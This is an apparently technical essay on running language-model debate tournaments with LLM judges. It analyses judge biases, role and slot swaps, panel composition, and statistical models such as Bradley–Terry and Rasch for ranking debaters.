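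To test whether the judge favours a particular style, the organiser could have an outside model rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same plain prose and ask the judge to decide again. A changed verdict would suggest that the original wording mattered but would not prove it, because the rewriting might also weaken an argument or repair a muddled one. The judge might also favour the rewriting model's style, but that would benefit both sides.

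An organiser who wants to measure what persuades informed people should keep the effect of style on those people and remove only the difference between their taste and the judge's.

### What a panel cancels

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels biases that favour opposite debaters. If one judge's bias favours A by 0.6 units and another's favours B by 0.6, the two average to zero. A bias that all the judges share remains, however many judges there are.

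A majority vote can amplify a bias that the judges share. Suppose A and B are equally good, but every judge favours long speeches, which gives A an advantage of 0.5 units. Each judge then picks A 62% of the time. If their verdicts are otherwise independent, a majority of three judges picks A 68% of the time, and a majority of nine picks A 78% of the time, because the judges' random errors tend to cancel but their shared bias does not. Reporting the average share of votes for A would keep the figure at 62%, which is still above the correct 50%.

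LLM judges seem to share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven datasets with ordered ratings. Noise in the labels may explain part of the gap, but agreement within a panel is poor evidence that its verdict is right. Polling one judge repeatedly does not replace a varied panel, since Yang and colleagues found that such juries add little when the errors are correlated.

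### Judges that discuss their verdicts

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of having language models judge together, using four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. In the debate version, a judge scored two chatbot answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could revise them over three rounds. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. In the meta-judge version, several models judged separately, then another model read their judgments and either selected one or wrote its own.

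Ma and colleagues measured bias by changing one feature of the prompt and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. When they padded one answer, a single judge kept its verdict on 72% to 79% of pairs. The table shows how much this consistency changed, in percentage points, when more models took part.

| Change to the prompt | After one round of debate | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
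| Padding one answer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Saying that most people prefer one answer | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning first | −11.1 | −2.0 |

All four falls in the debate column are statistically significant, and two more rounds did little to reverse them. With a meta-judge, the change for swapped answers is not significant, and the other three falls are small. Meta-judges with three or four models in the pool were about as consistent as a single judge, while those with two were slightly less consistent.

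Debate may amplify bias, as Ma and colleagues conclude, but their consistency measure falls whenever padding changes the verdict, whether the judge switches to the longer answer or the shorter one. A long exchange with a critic that looks for faults could lower consistency simply by making verdicts less stable. Separating the two explanations would require rerunning the unchanged prompt, as with slot swaps, and counting how many verdicts moved toward the padded answer.

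Discussion also makes judges less independent, because they read one another's reasoning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), LLM judges that deliberated with a person lost the accuracy they had gained from reading a debate. Separate votes are safer for an organiser who wants the judges' different preferences to cancel out.

### Adding a debiased judge

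Ma and colleagues also added a critic that used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that neither answer comes first. This critic largely prevented the fall in consistency. On one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini alone kept its verdict 79% of the time when the answers swapped places. After three rounds, it did so 65% of the time with a copy of itself as critic and 83% with the PINE critic. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the PINE critic restored consistency only to about the level of a single judge, or a little below it on the second benchmark.

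Including the same model in the pool of judges from which a meta-judge picks a judgment made little difference. The meta-judges picked its judgments less often than if they had chosen at random, perhaps because it was based on Qwen 1.5, which was older than the other models. A meta-judge has no information about which judgment is free of order effects and may pick the best explained one.

PINE removes only order effects, which swapping the debaters' slots can also address. Ma and colleagues tested PINE's effect only on order bias and did not test any of their systems for self-preference. Removing a judge's preference for certain styles would be harder, because no change to the input removes a debater's style without also changing the argument.

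### Excluding related judges

Auto-Arena excludes every judge from the debaters' model families, which removes the most obvious source of self-preference but gives different pairs of debaters different panels. Suppose debater A writes long speeches and the Llama judge favours length. A benefits when it debates a Yi model, but not when it debates a Llama model, because the rule then excludes that judge. A's results against the two opponents are therefore not directly comparable.

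Alternatively, the organiser can keep one judge from each family on every panel. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, each family would then get a quarter of the extra support its own judge gives it, or roughly 1 to 2 points. These advantages largely cancel when models from two families debate each other, unless a debater's family has no judge on the panel, or one family has two judges and the other has one.

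The composition of the panel can decide close contests. When Awuni and colleagues replaced the balanced panel with one that included a judge from the same model family as a contestant, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes changed. Shared family doesn't explain all of these changes. A panel of Gemma alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58% of comparisons, but Gemma changed its verdict 79% of the time when the answers swapped positions, so its tendency to pick the first answer probably explains much of the disagreement.

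If the organiser of a tournament uses a fixed panel of judges from model families with no debater in it, every pair has the same judges and no judge is related to a debater. But the strongest judges often belong to the families she most wants to rank. She can instead use a balanced panel and recompute the ranking without each judge in turn. If removing one judge swaps two debaters in the ranking, their order depends on that judge's preferences or errors, and she should report them as tied.

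## Swapping sides, seats and prompt order

Even an unbiased panel can give the win to whichever debater had the easier side or the better seat. Organisers deal with this by swapping the debaters' roles and having both versions judged. How well this works depends on which advantages they swap together and how they combine the verdicts.

### The arithmetic of a role swap

Suppose A is better than B by 0.4 in log-odds, and opening the debate as PRO lowers a debater's log-odds of winning by 0.8. When A opens as PRO, its log-odds are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, a 40% chance of winning. When B opens as PRO, A's log-odds are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, a 77% chance.

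The organiser sees only the win rates. If she converts 40% and 77% back to log-odds, their average is 0.4, which is A's lead, and half their difference is 0.8, which is the cost of the role. But this cost has several parts. Let $q$ be A's lead, and let $s$, $o$ and $p$ be what a debater gains from arguing PRO, from opening and from having the first slot in the prompt. If PRO always opens and the transcript keeps the speaking order, A's log-odds are

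$$q + (s + o + p) \text{ as PRO} \quad\text{and}\quad q - (s + o + p) \text{ as CON.}$$

The swap measures only the sum of the side and seat effects. If slots don't matter, a 0.2 handicap for arguing PRO and a 0.6 handicap for opening produce the same two win rates as a 1.4 handicap for arguing PRO and a 0.6 advantage for opening. This doesn't affect a ranking, because the sum cancels. It matters if the organiser wants to let the debaters speak simultaneously, since PRO's handicap would then be 0.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

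A swap doesn't cancel the effect of the judge's taste or any advantage from writing the questions, so both remain in the 0.4. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for a presentation style from quality, a limit discussed in the next section.

### Averaging win rates

It's simpler to average the win rates themselves across the two role assignments. *Arguing for the Truth* does this for each model in a small study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 50 factual questions under both assignments. In the invented example, A's average is 58.5%, close to the 59.9% it would win if roles made no difference. But the gap grows as the role's disadvantage increases.

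| Cost of opening as PRO | A wins as PRO | A wins as CON | A's average | A wins both | B wins both | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 59.9% | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 77% | 58.5% | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 7% | 97% | 51.8% | 7% | 3% | 90% |

A is equally good in all three rows, but its lead almost disappears from the average when the side disadvantage is 3. This can reverse a ranking if debaters meet on different motions. Suppose a third model, C, is better than B by only 0.2 units and debates it on balanced motions. C wins 55% of those debates, while A wins 51.8% of its debates with B on the lopsided motions, so C looks better than A.

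Averaging log-odds solves the problem only if the organiser has enough debates on each motion. If A has a 7% chance of winning each debate as PRO, it will lose 20 out of 20 about a quarter of the time, and the log-odds of a 0% win rate are minus infinity. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, treats the order of two models as meaningful, but not the size of the gap, when one wins nearly every comparison with the other.

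Pooling motions before taking log-odds doesn't work either. If opening as PRO lowers a debater's log-odds of winning by 3 on half the motions and raises them by 3 on the other half, A wins 51.8% overall in both roles. Averaging the log-odds for the two roles then gives 0.07 instead of 0.4, and the format looks perfectly balanced.

The organiser can avoid this by counting only the pairs of debates that one debater won outright. If $c$ is the cost of the role and chance affects the two verdicts independently, A's odds in the two debates multiply:

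$$\frac{P(A \text{ wins both})}{P(B \text{ wins both})} = e^{q-c} \times e^{q+c} = e^{2q}.$$

The disadvantage cancels out of the ratio, which is 2.2 to 1 in every row of the table before rounding. Half the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.4. This works even if the disadvantage differs from motion to motion, as long as A's lead is the same on all of them. But at a disadvantage of 3, nine pairs in ten are split and add nothing to the estimate.

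### Separating side, seat and slot

To find out why opening as PRO is hard, the organiser has to vary side and seat independently. That takes four debates on each motion, because A argues each side once from each seat. If arguing PRO carries a penalty of 0.2 and opening carries a penalty of 0.6, A's chances are as follows.

| | A opens | A closes |
|---|---|---|
| A argues PRO | 40% | 69% |
| A argues CON | 50% | 77% |

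A role swap covers only the 40% and 77% cells. Under the other explanation, in which arguing PRO subtracts 1.4 and opening adds 0.6, these two win rates stay the same, but A wins 17% of debates when it closes as PRO and 92% when it opens as CON. If the effects simply add up, any three cells are enough to separate them, and the fourth can be used to check whether they do.

Having CON open can be awkward because it has to attack a case that nobody has made yet. The organiser could instead keep PRO first and also run the opposite motion, so that the critics of cars open one debate and close the other. This separates any advantage one side of the subject has from the effect of speaking order, but the opener still has the burden of proof.

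The slot effect takes less work to isolate because swapping slots requires no new debate. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the documentation of a testing procedure, tests the direction of the bias by comparing the number of pairs in which the first slot wins both times with the number in which the second does. If the verdict flips in 12 pairs, 10 toward the first slot and 2 toward the second, a judge with no slot preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. By the same algebra as above, half the natural logarithm of 10/2, or 0.8, estimates the slot effect regardless of the difference in quality between the debaters.

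The table compares the designs for one pair of debaters, one motion and one judge. None of the designs removes the question writer's influence or the judge's taste.

| Design | What it cancels | What it estimates besides A's lead | What it leaves | Debates | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot swap | Slot | Slot effect | Side and seat effects | 1 | 2 |
| Role swap, slot following seat | Side, seat and slot | Their sum | The three parts joined | 2 | 2 |
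| Side and seat varied independently | Side, seat and slot | Side effect; seat and slot together | Seat joined to slot | 4 | 4 |
| Full factorial (every combination) | Side, seat and slot | Each effect and how they interact | Differences between motions | 4 | 8 |
| Fresh motion for every debate, roles at random | Side, seat and slot, on average over many motions | Average role effects, if roles vary independently | Chance differences between easy and hard roles | 1 | 1 |

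In a debate with replies, the slot swaps in the full factorial can change only the text around the transcript. Simultaneous rounds don't have this limit, and they have no seats to vary, so two debates and four judgments in total cover both side and slot. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses simultaneous rounds to avoid favouring the second speaker.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used this design, which takes less compute, with four debaters. Each of the six pairs debated every question twice, swapping positions, and the judge read each debate in both orders. This required 12 debates and 24 judgments per question, or 1,740 debates and 3,480 judgments for all 145 questions.

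The organiser can halve the number of judgments by randomising the slots instead of swapping them, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Over many debates, each debater then gets the first slot about equally often, but the organiser can't tell which verdicts depend on the order.

### Verdicts that change with the order

When a slot swap changes the winner, recent evaluations handle the conflicting verdicts differently. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts the pair as a tie, while *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random. If a tie is worth half a win, the two rules give the same result on average, but the random pick adds noise. *What Proves You Wrong* reports the unstable pairs separately, because averaging the two orders would hide that the verdict depended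 on the order.

Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts exaggerates differences in quality. If a judge without a slot preference would choose A 60% of the time, A wins 69% of the pairs with consistent verdicts, because a consistent verdict requires the same debater to win twice. The 69% comes from the same formula as before and is useful only if the organiser converts it back by halving the log-odds.

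In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They gave four small open models pairs of passages and asked which passage better answered a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages, so each pair had a correct answer. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose one passage each time. Yu and colleagues counted contradictory choices as ties.

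Depending on the model and the set of queries, the judges were right in both orders on 50% to 61% of pairs, were wrong in both on 4% to 10%, and contradicted themselves on 30% to 45%. (The published table gives 24% for one judge, but the rest of its row implies 30%.) Accuracy rises to between 85% and 93% if the contradictory judgments are excluded. But a judge that contradicts itself is right in one of the two orders, so a single judgment in a random order would have been right 72% to 77% of the time.

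Discarding these pairs also changes which judge looks better. On the 2019 queries, Qwen 3 8B scores 93% without them and Llama 3.2 3B scores 85%. If each had judged every pair only once, both would have been right about 73% or 74% of the time. Qwen contradicted itself more often, so the rule removed more of its difficult pairs.

Discarding the pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped leaves an unrepresentative sample. Yu and colleagues found that flips were more common when the human grades were closer, and Shi and colleagues found more flips between answers of similar quality. In a tournament, discarding flips therefore removes many of the close contests that decide the order of neighbouring debaters. The judge's stated confidence can't identify these contests from a single judgment, because on about three quarters of the flipped pairs, the models gave their choice a probability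 above 95% in both orders.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of models that judge edited images, describes the rule as filtering out instability without resolving it. One judge in the audit reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images changed places, but only 10.5% when it received the same prompt again. An organiser who kept only consistent verdicts from such a judge would lose most of her data because of a slot preference unrelated to the debaters. A more lenient rule in the audit keeps a winner if the judge names one in one order and calls a tie in the other, but it still discards pairs in which the two orders produce opposite winners.

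Split role swaps raise a different problem because both verdicts can be right. Each debater may have argued better than the other when it was CON. If the organiser keeps only pairs in which one debater won both debates, balanced motions count for more. In the first table, 52% of pairs meet that condition on a motion without a role effect, compared with 10% when opening as PRO is a disadvantage of 3. This doesn't matter if A's lead is the same on every motion, but if A is strongest on balanced motions, the result overstates its average lead.

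Incomplete pairs can also bias the results. Suppose A refuses to argue one side of 20 motions out of 100, and the organiser drops those motions. If A wins half its debates on the other 80 but would have won only 20% on the dropped ones, its score is 50% instead of 44%. Keeping the debates A did complete on those motions would be no better, because A would have argued only the side it found acceptable. The organiser can count a refusal as a loss if she also wants to measure willingness to argue any side. Otherwise, she can drop the motion for every debater, though the results then apply only to motions that all of them will argue.

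A debater can also abandon its side mid-debate. In *Arguing for the Truth*, both debaters changed their assigned answers in several mathematics and physics debates. Some debaters defending a wrong answer admitted the mistake and proposed working out the right one together. Excluding these debates would remove the cases where the assigned answer was hardest to defend.

### Debaters that are better at one role

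So far, A has been better than B by the same amount in every role. Suppose instead that A is good at attacking a case but not at building one. It is better by 1.0 when it closes as CON and worse by 0.2 when it opens as PRO. Opening as PRO still lowers a debater's log-odds by 0.8, and closing as CON still raises them by 0.8. A's log-odds are then −1.0 as PRO and 1.8 as CON. Their average is again 0.4, but the role effect now appears to be 1.4 instead of 0.8.

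Those results would look the same if A were better by 0.4 in both roles and opening as PRO were a disadvantage of 1.4. To tell the two cases apart, the organiser needs results from other debaters on the same motions. If the disadvantage is about 0.8 in most other pairings, the extra 0.6 comes from the particular strengths of A and B.

The average of 0.4 correctly measures who argues better when both roles count equally. If the organiser wants a model to find flaws in other people's proposals, A's lead of 1.0 as CON is more relevant. She can still weight the roles either way after swapping them, but reporting only the average weights them equally.

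The same applies to the choice of motions. If A is better than B by 1.4 on science motions and worse by 0.6 on political ones, A leads by 0.4 on an equal mix. A leads by 0.9 if there are three science motions for every political one, but B leads by 0.1 if those proportions are reversed.

A model's opinions could cause such differences. Before running their debates, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their views on 300 subjective questions, five times each. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. They then compared each model's results when arguing for and against its own view, and found that models persuade better when they believe what they argue.

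This comparison leaves another explanation open. If both models hold the same view, only the debater assigned to that side has the advantage of defending what it believes. That side may also be easier to argue, or the judge may agree with it. If the debaters swap roles, the same side benefits in both debates, just as it would from an uneven motion.

A researcher can separate the effect of the debaters' beliefs from a real advantage for PRO by comparing different pairs of models on the same question. Suppose defending one's own view adds 0.3 units, arguing against it subtracts 0.3, and PRO has a real advantage of 0.2. If both debaters believe PRO, a role swap shows a PRO advantage of 0.8, because the belief effect always helps the PRO debater and hurts the CON debater. If they disagree, both defend their own views in one role assignment and both argue against them in the other, so the belief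 effects cancel and the advantage is only 0.2. The difference between the two results comes from the debaters' beliefs, since the question and the judge are the same.

### Debaters that choose their own side

Carro and colleagues ran sequential debates in which one model chose the position it preferred to defend and the other got the opposite one. The pair then debated again, and the second model chose. If both preferred the same position, each defended it once, as in an ordinary role swap. If they preferred opposite positions, each model argued the same side both times.

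If model A always chooses PRO and model B always chooses CON, repeating their debates cannot separate skill from side. If A wins 77% of the debates, A might be the better debater by 1.2 units, or the two might be equally skilled and PRO easier to argue by 1.2 units. Letting each model open in turn would average out the seat effect but not the side effect.

Using only the questions on which both debaters wanted the same side would restore the role swap but introduce another selection effect. Debaters are more likely to want the same side when it is clearly more attractive, so the remaining questions may be unusually lopsided.

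The organiser may also want to measure how well a model chooses its side, since this requires judging in advance which case will persuade. She should then measure it separately by recording each model's choice before assigning both sides to both models. Carro and colleagues assigned sides this way in their simultaneous debates.

Swapping sides is also difficult when a debater's reasons for choosing its side become part of the debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a critic reasons about which stance to take, and both debaters can see that reasoning for the rest of the debate. If the organiser forced the critic to take the opposite stance, it would have to argue against its own reasoning.

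### The LLM Debate Benchmark

The LLM Debate Benchmark ranks models using pairs of debates in which the models swap roles. Its README of June 2026 lists 683 topics, 1,569 rated pairs and 9,990 judge decisions. That is about two pairs per topic and, if all the decisions belong to rated pairs, about three decisions per debate. In *Debate Championship for LLMs*, each matchup was a single debate, so the results couldn't show whether the winner had been given the easier side.

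PRO always opens and CON always closes in the benchmark, so swapping roles cancels the combined effect of side and seat but can't separate the two. The README reports a mean "presented-side bias" of 0.156. If this is the difference between the two sides' shares of the wins, the favoured side wins about 58% of the time (log-odds of 0.3). If it is the distance from an even split, the favoured side wins 66% of the time (log-odds of 0.6). Either way, side and seat together matter enough to decide many close debates, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the bias would remain if CON sometimes opened. The benchmark also has only about two pairs per topic, which is too few to identify especially lopsided topics.

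The judges agree on about 85% of verdicts when ties are excluded, but on 58% when they are included. Excluding ties makes the judges look more alike for much the same reason that dropping contradictory verdicts made Yu and colleagues' judges look more accurate. Both figures are worth reporting because disagreeing about whether a debate had a clear winner is milder than disagreeing about who won.

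The organisers could have CON open the debate on a subset of topics. With two extra debates per pair of models on, say, 100 topics, they could estimate the side and seat effects separately without doubling the cost of the benchmark.

### Why more judgments don't replace more motions

The 9,990 decisions in the benchmark carry less information than that number suggests, because several judges read the same debate. If PRO and CON win equally often and two judges agree 85% of the time, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.7. The usual formula for correlated observations gives the number of independent verdicts that $n$ judges are worth:

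$$\frac{n}{1 + 0.7(n-1)}.$$

Three judges provide as much information as 1.25 independent verdicts, and an unlimited number would provide only as much as 1.4. The extra judges may still help balance out one another's preferences, but they add little precision.

Debates on the same topic aren't independent either. If a topic suits A, it will probably suit A again in a rerun. If all 9,990 decisions were independent, an overall figure such as PRO's share of the wins would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. If each topic gave only one independent result, the margin would be almost 4 points. The true margin is probably between the two, depending on how similar the results within a topic are.

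For two particular debaters, three sources of variation add up. A's share of the wins varies between motions, between reruns of the same motion, and between judgments of the same transcripts. Suppose the standard deviations (the typical sizes of these variations) are 20, 30 and 20 percentage points. With 100 motions, one role-swapped pair on each and one judgment per debate, the standard error of A's average is

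$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2 + 30^2 + 20^2}{100}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points.}$$

Collecting ten judgments per debate reduces only the last term and lowers the standard error to 3.7 points. Running a second role-swapped pair on each motion reduces the last two terms and lowers the standard error to 3.2 points. Using 200 motions with one pair on each reduces all three terms and lowers it to 2.9 points. This requires as many debates as running the second pair, and a fifth as many judgments as collecting ten per debate.

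Role swaps can still be worthwhile despite the argument for using more motions. If A's lead is 0.4 on every motion and opening as PRO is a disadvantage of 0.8, debating 100 motions twice, with roles swapped, gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 fresh motions with roles assigned at random. If the disadvantage is 3, the standard errors are 1.5 and 3.5 points. Swapping is therefore most useful when motions are lopsided, and fresh motions become more useful the more A's lead depends on the subject.

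The error bars also have to reflect the design. *What Proves You Wrong* counts two judgments of the same pair in opposite orders as one observation, because counting them separately would double the apparent sample. That alone would make the error bars about 30% too narrow. A tournament organiser can avoid this by drawing whole motions at random with replacement, keeping each motion's debates and judgments together, and recalculating the ranking for each draw. If debaters A and B often change places, she needs more motions to tell them apart. Near-duplicates don't help much, since a motion about banning cars in towns would probably favour the same debater as one about banning them in cities.

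## Statistical models and the limits of what they can separate

Role swaps cancel an advantage by balancing it across debaters. If a tournament isn't fully balanced, perhaps because some debates failed or some models met more often than others, the organiser can instead estimate the advantage and subtract it. A statistical model does this for many debaters, motions and judges at once. It can separate an advantage from the debaters' strengths only if the two vary separately, but the software will often report an estimate even when they don't.

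### Adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model

In the basic model, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between two strengths, $\theta_i - \theta_j$. To extend it, the organiser has to record more about each verdict than who won. If debater $i$ argues PRO against $j$ on motion $m$ and judge $r$ decides, she can write

$$\text{log-odds that } i \text{ wins} = \theta_i - \theta_j + s_m + o\,O + p_r P + f F + c\,(L_i - L_j).$$

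$s_m$ is PRO's advantage on the motion. $O$ is 1 if PRO opens and −1 if CON does, so $o$ is the value of opening. $P$ is 1 if the prompt lists PRO first and −1 if it lists CON first, and $p_r$ is the judge's preference for the first slot. $F$ is 1 if only $i$ comes from the judge's model family, −1 if only $j$ does, and 0 otherwise, so $f$ is the judge's preference for models from its own family. $L$ is the length of a debater's speeches, and $c$ is the value of extra length.

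Katoch and colleagues point out that standard logistic regression software can fit such a model. The program gives each debater a column of data, with 1 for debates in which it argues PRO, −1 for debates in which it argues CON and 0 for the rest. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) codes the answers in a French chatbot arena in much the same way and adds columns for differences in length and formatting. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the program has to fix the zero point, for example by making the strengths sum to zero.

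Suppose A and B are equally good, the first slot is worth 0.5 units, and A's text comes first in 80% of their debates. A wins 57% of them, so the basic model estimates A's lead at 0.3 units. The extended model compares A's results in the two slots. Whoever is listed first wins 62% of the time, whether that is A or B, so the model estimates A's lead at zero.

The slot term needs a separate value for each judge. If one judge's preference for the first slot is +1 and another's is −1, a single shared term would be near zero and correct for neither preference.

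### Motions and judges as random effects

With only about two pairs of debates per topic, as in the LLM Debate Benchmark, the organiser can't reliably estimate a separate imbalance for every topic. If PRO won every debate on a topic, the best-fitting imbalance would be infinite. With only one debate per topic, the imbalances alone could explain all the results, and the organiser would learn nothing about the debaters from the model.

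A random-effects model treats the imbalances as draws from one distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its mean and spread from all the motions together. It then pulls each motion's estimate toward the mean, more strongly if the motion has few debates. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 1, the estimate of 0.9 for the car motion, which came from 40 debates, would shrink to 0.8. The same estimate from four debates would shrink to about 0.4.

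Judges can have random effects too, but three or four judges are too few to give a good estimate of how much judges vary in general. The organiser might as well give each one a fixed effect instead.

This method assumes that a motion's imbalance is unrelated to who argues PRO. Assigning roles at random makes this true on average. If debaters choose their sides, a model that is good at spotting the easier side wins more debates. The shrunken imbalance estimate accounts for only part of those extra wins, and the rest inflate the model's estimated strength.

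### Judges that seem insensitive to quality

The equation above also assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to a difference in quality. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It divides the difference in strength by a number specific to each judge, which is small for a judge that sharply separates good texts from bad ones and large for an erratic one. The model estimates these numbers from the comparisons, without human labels, and gives the sharper judges more influence on the ranking. To deal with slot preferences, Qian and colleagues first average each judge's probabilities over the two orders.

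*OSCAR* shows that this averaging makes a judge with a slot preference look less sensitive than it is. Let $D$ be the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first text minus the share in which it picks the second. For texts of similar quality, a model without the slot term estimates the judge's sensitivity at about $1 - D^2$ times its true value. If a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the estimate is about 36% of the true value. The compressed ranking in the first section is an example of this effect.

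Such a judge does deserve less weight, because the slot determines many of its verdicts. Each verdict carries 36% as much information about a small quality difference as one from an equally sensitive judge with no slot preference, by the usual formula for logistic models. But a model without a slot term would put the figure at only 13%, because the formula squares the reduced sensitivity.

*OSCAR* fits a statistical model that estimates each judge's sensitivity along with its own terms for slot, length and family. The researchers tested it on 65,208 published judgments of chatbot answers from four datasets. In one dataset, they estimated slot preferences from some questions and sensitivities from others. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the fall in sensitivity closely matched the $1 - D^2$ prediction. Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the statistical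 model included its slot preference. In a related fit, averaging the two orders instead gave Llama 4 Scout only 54% of its adjusted sensitivity, although the median judge kept 93%.

Statistical adjustment cannot recover information that a judge's choices don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its sensitivity was zero even with a term for answer position.

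On MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts, the model without a slot term ranked Claude v1 first, while the adjusted model ranked GPT-4 first, as human voters did. This match with human voters gives the adjustment only modest support, because the data include only six chatbots and the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two. The slot term also improved predictions of verdicts on unseen questions in all four datasets, while length and family made much less difference.

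In simulations with known strengths, collecting more verdicts made the confidence intervals less reliable when the model left out the biases. As the number of judgments rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of the basic model's 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 55% to 36%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. *OSCAR*'s intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time when the calculation treated judgments on the same prompt as related, and 83% to 84% of the time when it did not.

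### Models for scores

Some judges give scores as well as naming a winner, like GPT-4 with its scale from 1 to 10 in the debates run by Moniri and colleagues. Simply averaging scores assumes that a step from 6 to 7 means as much as a step from 9 to 10, and it puts a debater at a disadvantage if its judges happen to be strict. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give its standard form, in which the log-odds of a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ are

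$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

For a debate, $\theta_n$ would be the quality of speech $n$, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $i$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of judge $j$, and $\tau_k$ the threshold for the step from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. Suppose a speech has a quality of 1.5, the criterion a difficulty of 0.3, and the step from 6 to 7 a threshold of 0.5. A judge with a severity of 0.7 is equally likely to give a 6 or a 7. For a judge with a severity of −0.3, the log-odds of giving a 7 rather than a 6 are 1, which means a 73% chance of a 7 and a 27% chance of a 6 if the judge gives one of those two scores.

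If the same judges score both debaters, their severity lowers both scores and mostly cancels when the scores are compared. Severity matters more when different debates have different panels, as in Auto-Arena. A severity term applies equally to everyone a judge scores, so it can't account for a judge that is lenient only toward its own model family. The statistical model needs an additional term for that combination of judge and debater.

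The thresholds can also show whether a judge uses the scale sensibly. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. If an organiser finds disordered thresholds on a ten-point scale, they can merge neighbouring scores and refit the statistical model.

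If all the raters are language models, they also determine what the scale means. The scale fitted to the nine models ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it placed the most severe questions much further apart. Sachdeva and Boudol measured the models against people by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the human values and estimating only the models' severity and thresholds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and LLM ratings of summaries.

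Katoch and colleagues combine scores and comparisons in one model, in which both depend on a single strength for each contestant. Scores add information about how well the judge thought each contestant argued, which comparisons lack, since a judge who prefers A to B may think both argued badly.

### Why verdicts can't separate a fixed trait from quality

The extended model cannot remove every bias for which the organiser can write down a term. Suppose A always writes long speeches, B medium ones and C short ones, which gives them length scores of 2, 1 and 0. After thousands of debates with balanced roles, A beats B 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), B beats C 65% of the time (0.6) and A beats C 73% of the time (1.0). The table shows three explanations for these results.

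| Value of one unit of length | A's quality | B's quality | C's quality | Best debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | B |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | C |

All three predict exactly the same verdicts. In the last row, A is worse than B by 0.3, but its extra unit of length adds 0.7, so its log-odds of winning are 0.4, as in the first row.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves in four steps that this happens with any fixed trait and any number of comparisons. In the proof, each contestant $i$ has a free quality $\theta_i$ and a trait $x_i$ that never changes, such as length in the example.

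1. If $a$ appears first and $b$ second, the log-odds that $a$ wins are $\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$, where $c$ is the judge's taste for the trait and $\kappa$ its preference for the first slot.
2. Choose any number $\delta$. Add $\delta x_i$ to every contestant's quality and subtract $\delta$ from $c$.
3. The difference in quality grows by $\delta(x_a - x_b)$, and the trait term shrinks by the same amount, so the log-odds don't change.
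4. This is true of every possible comparison. No collection of verdicts can therefore favour the old values over the new ones, and only the sum $\theta_i + c x_i$ can be estimated, up to a constant shared by all contestants.

This argument does not apply to the slot preference, because the order can vary while the contestants stay the same. No change to the debaters' strengths can produce the same effect, since a change that helps A in one order also helps it in the other.

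The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is well known in psychometrics, but warns about how researchers apply it. They add a length term to the model and report the result as quality without length bias. The software can return a coefficient for that term only because it also applies a prior or a penalty that favours small values. In effect, this assumes that quality and length are unrelated and attributes their shared pattern to bias.

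In the three-debater example, which debater ranks first depends on the strength of the penalty on the length coefficient. If it is as strong as the penalty on the qualities, the paper's formula gives a coefficient of 0.33, and A still ranks first. If it is a tenth as strong, which is the paper's default, the coefficient is 0.48, and B ranks first.

The researchers checked the result on verdicts from four open models, using 48 sets of texts. For each value of $c$, they refitted everything else and measured how well the model fit the verdicts. The fit was the same to four decimal places for every value, even when they collected 26 times as many comparisons. This confirms the algebra and the code more than it tests the judges, because the fit cannot change with $c$ whatever the judges do.

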